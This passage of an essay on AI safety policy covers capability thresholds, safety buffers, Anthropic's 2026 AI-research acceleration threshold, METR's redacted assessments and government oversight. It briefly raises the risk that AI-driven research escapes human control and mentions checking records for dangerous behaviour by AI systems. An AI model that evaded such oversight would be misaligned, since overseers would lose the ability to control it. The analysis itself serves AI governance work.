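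OpenAI made a similar choice that summer. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biology and chemistry as one of three areas in which new capabilities could cause severe harm. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in that area when it can give novices meaningful help. In June, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it was adding safeguards as its models improved, although its o3 model was still below the threshold. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* quotes OpenAI as rejecting the idea that it could "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing its safeguards.

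The following month OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* identifies as the first model the company treated as High in biology. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on threats from weapons of mass destruction, praises OpenAI for using the label "even without definitive evidence of risk". The label didn't prevent the release. According to BGR, a technology news site, OpenAI had promised to hold back a High model only until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks, as it evidently was by then.

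Both companies were therefore cautious about what their models could do, and more confident about their safeguards. That confidence needs strong evidence. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes an OpenAI official as saying that the company needs "near perfection". He was right to set the standard so high, because even a filter that misses only one harmful request in 1,000 will let through about ten of every 10,000.

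### Safety buffers

A developer can also act before a model reaches a threshold. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind describes a *safety buffer*, a set distance below the threshold. The company acts when tests show a model within that distance, because the model might cross the threshold before the next test. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far below" expresses the same idea without giving a distance.

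A buffer, like the margin in a nuclear weapon, has to be larger than the possible error. It differs in that the model has to stay below a point of danger instead of above a point of failure.

A buffer has to allow for at least three sources of error: growth in capability between tests, ability that the evaluators failed to elicit, and uncertainty about which test score corresponds to the real danger. Suppose evaluators think a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on some test. If scores rise by 2 points a month and tests take place every six months, the model could gain 12 points before the next test. Better prompts and tools might add 10, and the danger might begin 15 points lower than the evaluators think. A buffer that covered all three errors would be 37 points.

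| What the buffer allows for | Size of buffer | Score at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests | 12 | 68 |
| Growth and weak elicitation | 22 | 58 |
| Growth, weak elicitation and doubt about the threshold | 37 | 43 |
| The same, with progress twice as fast | 49 | 31 |

Adding the errors is cautious because it assumes that they all occur together. But as the last row shows, a buffer wide enough to cover every doubt may include most of the models that a company would want to sell. It is then no different from a rule that treats all of them as dangerous.

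Evaluators could estimate two of these quantities from records. They can track how scores have risen from one model to the next, and they can retest old models with newer tools to see how much earlier testers missed. Project Naptime did something like this with GPT-4 Turbo. The third quantity is hard to estimate because nobody has results linking a biology score to a real weapon.

No developer seems to have published a calculation of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Google DeepMind gives more detail than other companies about what goes into its safety cases, but gives no numerical confidence level or safety margin. The review also objects that the company appears to write a safety case after assessing a model's capabilities, and recommends writing it before developing the model. This would make it harder to choose a margin because the finished model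 meets it.

### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the AI research threshold in its safety policy. The company meets this threshold if AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The concern is that people may no longer be able to follow or control research that AI systems mostly carry out. Anthropic described the decision as "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed in current models.

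In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares successive versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A day before the final announcement, it published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, a judgment it made with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research.

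The policy allows for this by counting a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". A doubling means one year brings as much progress as two would have at the earlier pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. Counting expected doublings is sensible because benchmark scores lag behind the research, showing faster progress only after the work that produced it is over.

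Anthropic had been more reassuring in August, when it put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. It did warn that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the unpublished version of the same report, Anthropic wrote that it was plausible the company exceeded the factor of 2 overall, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

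METR, which read both versions, calculated from the unpublished figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not. So METR's complaint was mainly about the wording, since a reader who sees only "less than 2" could easily imagine 1.3 rather than 1.97.

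METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's evidence in May, finding that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. Part of the report's argument relied on a survey of staff about how they used the models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk.

METR published its own estimate on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

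The estimate of 1.9 is only 0.1 below the threshold of 2, while the upper end of the interval is 0.9 above the estimate. A weapons scientist would calculate a ratio of margin to uncertainty of about 0.11, which is far too low to rule out a crossing. The comparison is rough because METR's baseline differs somewhat from the one in Anthropic's policy. Still, Anthropic had good reason to treat the threshold as met even without a forecast.

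The threshold is also higher than it sounds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must work to double overall progress. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they must do so perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two count equally and only labour speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, settles on roughly ten times because good ideas get harder to find. The model behind this estimate is very simple, though Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of about twelve.

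Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for recording all critical development work, checking those records for dangerous behaviour by people or AI systems, and publishing further reports. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone.

### What the redactions left out

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

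A reader can therefore examine little besides the benchmark figures, which don't settle the matter alone. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Cotra notes that the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are missing. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's analysis of what might slow progress down is also missing. The forecasts for future models are the most serious omission, because Anthropic's own decision depends on what it expects.

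Anthropic said it withheld the missing details because they could help other developers speed up. This is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, because a faster race would make the problem worse. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having the assessment at all. Full publication might not have ended the argument. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it.

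### Release, test further or withhold

Developers who can't rule out a danger have mostly added safeguards and released the model. The best argument for this is that they can act before settling what the model can do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out the reasoning. The developer accepts that the unprotected model would give real help to an attacker, expresses the acceptable risk as a number, and tries to show that the safeguards keep the actual risk below it.

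If a developer is unsure how capable a model is, it is also unsure how strong the safeguards need to be. Suppose a developer will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI-assisted attack each year, and estimates that the unprotected model would create a chance of 1 in 100. Safeguards that prevent nine attacks in ten would just meet that limit. If the unprotected risk is really 1 in 10, the same safeguards leave a risk of 1 in 100, ten times the limit. Safeguards also slow the service, block some legitimate scientists, and offer little protection for an openly released model.

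Others would demand stronger tests before acting. A developer that adds safeguards on suspicion may never learn whether they were needed or strong enough. If it does so for every new model, the finding "we could not rule it out" no longer distinguishes one model from another. Stronger tests would also give officials a reason to impose burdens that suspicion alone can't justify. For this to work, evaluators have to set capability thresholds while they design a test, rather than debate them once it is under way, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues.

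The main drawback of demanding better evidence is the time it takes. A laboratory trial with volunteers can take months and still be inconclusive, as Active Site's largely was. If a developer released the model without new safeguards in the meantime, the demand for better evidence would make people less safe. This objection is much weaker if the developer applies the safeguards while the tests continue, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Anthropic said it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

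The remaining option is to withhold the model. A company can loosen restrictions later, but it can't recall published weights or undo an attack. The case for withholding it is strongest when the harm would be very large and nobody can say how likely the safeguards are to fail.

Withholding a model also withholds its benefits. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind points to gains in education, medicine and science and says that decisions to forgo them "require significant evidence". That puts the burden of proof on those who fear harm, whereas Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 put it on those who claimed safety. The two rules apply to different choices, and adding a classifier sacrifices much less than cancelling a product.

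A company that holds back alone may also lose ground to less careful rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. It later did slow down to a limited extent. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

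For a closed model that its developer can monitor and withdraw, adding safeguards while testing continues seems the most reasonable choice, provided the safeguards have been rigorously tested. The case for waiting is much stronger for an open model. Neither choice does much about the threshold for AI research, because a company's own use of its models speeds up that research before any release. So far, Anthropic has responded by experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

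### Who checks the decision

Governments have begun to regulate these decisions, but mostly by requiring companies to disclose how they make them.

| Arrangement | What it requires | Evidence that a danger is absent? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal testing agreements (May 2026) | Companies submit models before release for government tests | None that the public knows of, because the terms are secret |
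| EU code of practice (2025) | Companies that sign must assess severe risks, report to the EU's AI Office and release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable | Partly; they must argue that the risk is acceptable, by criteria they set |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers | No, only disclosure |
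| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | No, only disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | No, but an outsider audits the developer |
| OpenAI's safety cases (November 2026) | An evidence-based argument and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release | Partly; the evidence may concern safeguards instead of inability |

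The EU code comes closest to the reasoning behind nuclear safety margins. A company that signs it must include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the tests, but signing is voluntary and the company chooses the size of the margin.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes OpenAI's safety cases, which are stricter than the state laws in requiring someone to argue that a model is safe enough before it moves on. But they are less binding, because OpenAI can change its own rule at any time.

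A published framework lets outsiders notice when a company breaks a promise, and an auditor may find a skipped test that no reader would detect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first state to require audits of large frontier developers. But a company could comply with all three state laws and still release a model whose dangers it could not rule out.

The independent review of weapons, in which a rival laboratory can redo the calculations, goes further than any of these arrangements. METR's access to Anthropic is the nearest equivalent, and it has improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report using only the company's internal text. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. For the November assessment,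 METR had extensive internal data and the right to disclose that redactions had been made.

All of this still depends on the company's consent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not. Congress receives the weapons laboratories' secret assessments every year, but it has no such standing right to the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena that evidence.
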